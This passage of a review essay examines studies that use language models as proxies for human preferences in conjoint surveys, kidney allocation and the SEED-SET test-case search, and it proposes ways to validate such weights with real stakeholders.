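The success in the top row means less than it seems to. For example, people might choose the profile with the first of two equally common levels 55% of the time, while a model with exactly the opposite preference chooses it 45% of the time. The distance between them on Hung and colleagues' scale would be only 0.07, and their test allows up to 0.3. They also required a high correlation between the two sets of frequencies, but this is easy to achieve when attributes have different numbers of levels, because a level that appears in half of all profiles will usually appear more often among the chosen ones than a level that appears in a tenth, whatever anyone prefers.

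The errors in effect sizes matter more to someone who wants weights. The typical error was frequently above 0.05, about the median effect in widely cited experiments of this kind, so the error was often as large as the effect being measured. For many attributes, switching models also changed the estimate by more than the ordinary sampling error. If a housing office surveyed a language model instead of its applicants, its choice of model would therefore partly determine the weights.

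Hung and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit, because the models may have read the published studies. That would be too pessimistic about newer models, since they deliberately used affordable ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Their artificial participants also had only demographic details, while Park's had a two-hour interview. Interviews may well be the better approach, but they remove most of the savings, because an office that interviews its applicants for two hours could ask them about the flat directly.

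### Models and people on who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models on choices between patients, using scenarios from three earlier studies of people. In obvious cases, where the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people do. When only the number of dependants differed, the models disagreed with one another, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependants.

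The models also compared the eight patient profiles, varying in age, drinking and health, that 289 people had ranked for the kidney exchange. Every model agreed with people on the top two and the bottom two. Among the middle four, people put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes preferred an older patient to a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. A weighted sum could reproduce the DeepSeek models' choices only if age had more weight than drinking and health combined.

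The disagreement was greatest on pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to divide opinion. Most models often sided with the human minority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to waiting time. Tests on easy cases would not reveal these differences, because a patient who is better in every respect would be chosen under any weights.

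The models' answers also varied much less than people's, with only a small share going against a model's own majority answer. The paper argues that a model should be compared with the population it is supposed to represent, because an organisation using a single model would get that model's answers every time. This is its reply to the objection that asking one model 60 times is like asking one person 60 times, and that a single person is fairly consistent too. The reply is reasonable for a system that makes decisions. For a survey, a researcher could use many models or many invented personalities, although the conjoint results suggest that demographic details alone are not enough.

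The best result came from training on human answers. The data contained 40 decisions from each of 132 people. Training on the first 30 from each person raised the accuracy of Qwen-3-14B, an open model, on the remaining decisions from 58.0% to 76.7%. The model had no information about who was answering, so it could at best predict the majority's choice in each case, and some errors were unavoidable. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 77.6%, so the language model's general knowledge of human values added nothing measurable once real answers were available.

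Training also taught the models to flip a coin when that was an option, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip a coin in over three quarters of the cases where the person had.

### A model that follows written preferences

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for revealing test cases for automated systems such as power grids and firefighting drones. One statistical model learns how each test case affects measurable results like cost. Another learns how stakeholders value those results, from comparisons between two cases at a time. The language model GPT-4o makes these comparisons in place of the stakeholders. The method then picks new cases that are either informative or likely to rank highly.

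In the larger power-grid test, 40 numbers describe where to install small generators and how to set them. Parashar and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to prefer whichever of two plans better covers under-served areas, or the cheaper one if their coverage is within 0.5, and to ignore everything else. They then judge the search by their own formula, coverage minus half the cost, on which it beats all the competing methods.

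The test is circular because the same team wrote the preference, the instructions to the model and the measure used to judge the results. It shows that the search works, even in a space so large that a simpler method failed, but not that any resident or grid operator wants what the prompt describes.

The instructions even conflict with the method's own assumptions. Take three invented plans:

| Plan | Coverage | Cost | Coverage minus half the cost |
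|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 |

A and B are within 0.5 of each other on coverage, so the cheaper B wins. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C are 0.8 apart, so A beats C. The method assumes that a utility function lies behind the answers, but no utility function can produce this cycle, and the formula ranks C above A. Such conflicts may have been rare among the plans encountered in the search. When Parashar and colleagues ranked plans by GPT-4o's choices, the trends roughly matched the formula's.

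In the drone test, Parashar and colleagues also varied the language model, its randomness and the prompt wording, and the average score stayed between 5.2 and 5.4. Hung and colleagues found large differences between models, but they left the model to supply the preferences. Parashar and colleagues told the model what to prefer, and several models can follow the same instruction.

In another test, GPT-4o was asked to balance fairly the concerns of four groups, including policymakers and utility operators. When the operators' concerns no longer included cost, the search moved to more expensive plans with better coverage, which makes sense. But the model must have weighted the groups somehow, and those weights appear nowhere, so nobody could dispute them.

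One check used human data from a survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. GPT-4o saw examples from 12 people and then judged which of two simulated travellers was more likely to fly. The table compares the average of the travellers GPT-4o picked with the average of the people who really flew.

| Average | Real air travellers | Picked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 124.8 | 115.3 |
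| Waiting time | 46.5 | 86.9 |
| Income | 41.7 | 63.3 |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Parashar and colleagues count income among the closest matches, although the travellers the model chose earned about 50% more. They attribute the long waiting times to the simulator, which is plausible because the model could choose only among the travellers it was shown. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of how well the model understands travellers.

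### Tests with real stakeholders

The easiest improvement is to check predictions against human answers that the method has not used, as the kidney study and the heart survey did. Researchers could also set aside all the answers from some participants, since a system will serve stakeholders who were never asked. They should compare the result with a simple method, such as equal weights or a decision tree, and with how often people give the same answer when asked again. At an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 7 percentage points with 130 answers and 2 with 1,300, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

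A formula can predict people's choices even if they would not want it to decide for them. To find out whether they would, researchers have to show them its decisions. A bank could take 100 past loan applications and show borrowers, loan officers and regulators what two or three different rules would have decided, without revealing which rule came from their own answers. If people approve of whichever rule they see, their approval is weak evidence that they want that rule. The sample should include people who would have lost out under the rule. Researchers should also explain the consequences and ask again, because such explanations changed minds on the lung committee.

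Field trials can then test what happens when the decisions have real consequences. A food charity could alternate weekly between its old method and a new algorithm and compare where the food goes, how far volunteers drive and how often staff overrule the recommendation. A housing office could first run its formula alongside the caseworkers without acting on it, and ask for an explanation of both decisions whenever they differ. Randomising who gets an organ would be much harder to justify, but a network could introduce new weights region by region. For lungs, a regional rollout might have separated the effect of the new score from the effect of having more donors. A trial can also reveal problems that simulations leave out, such as organs going to people out of turn.
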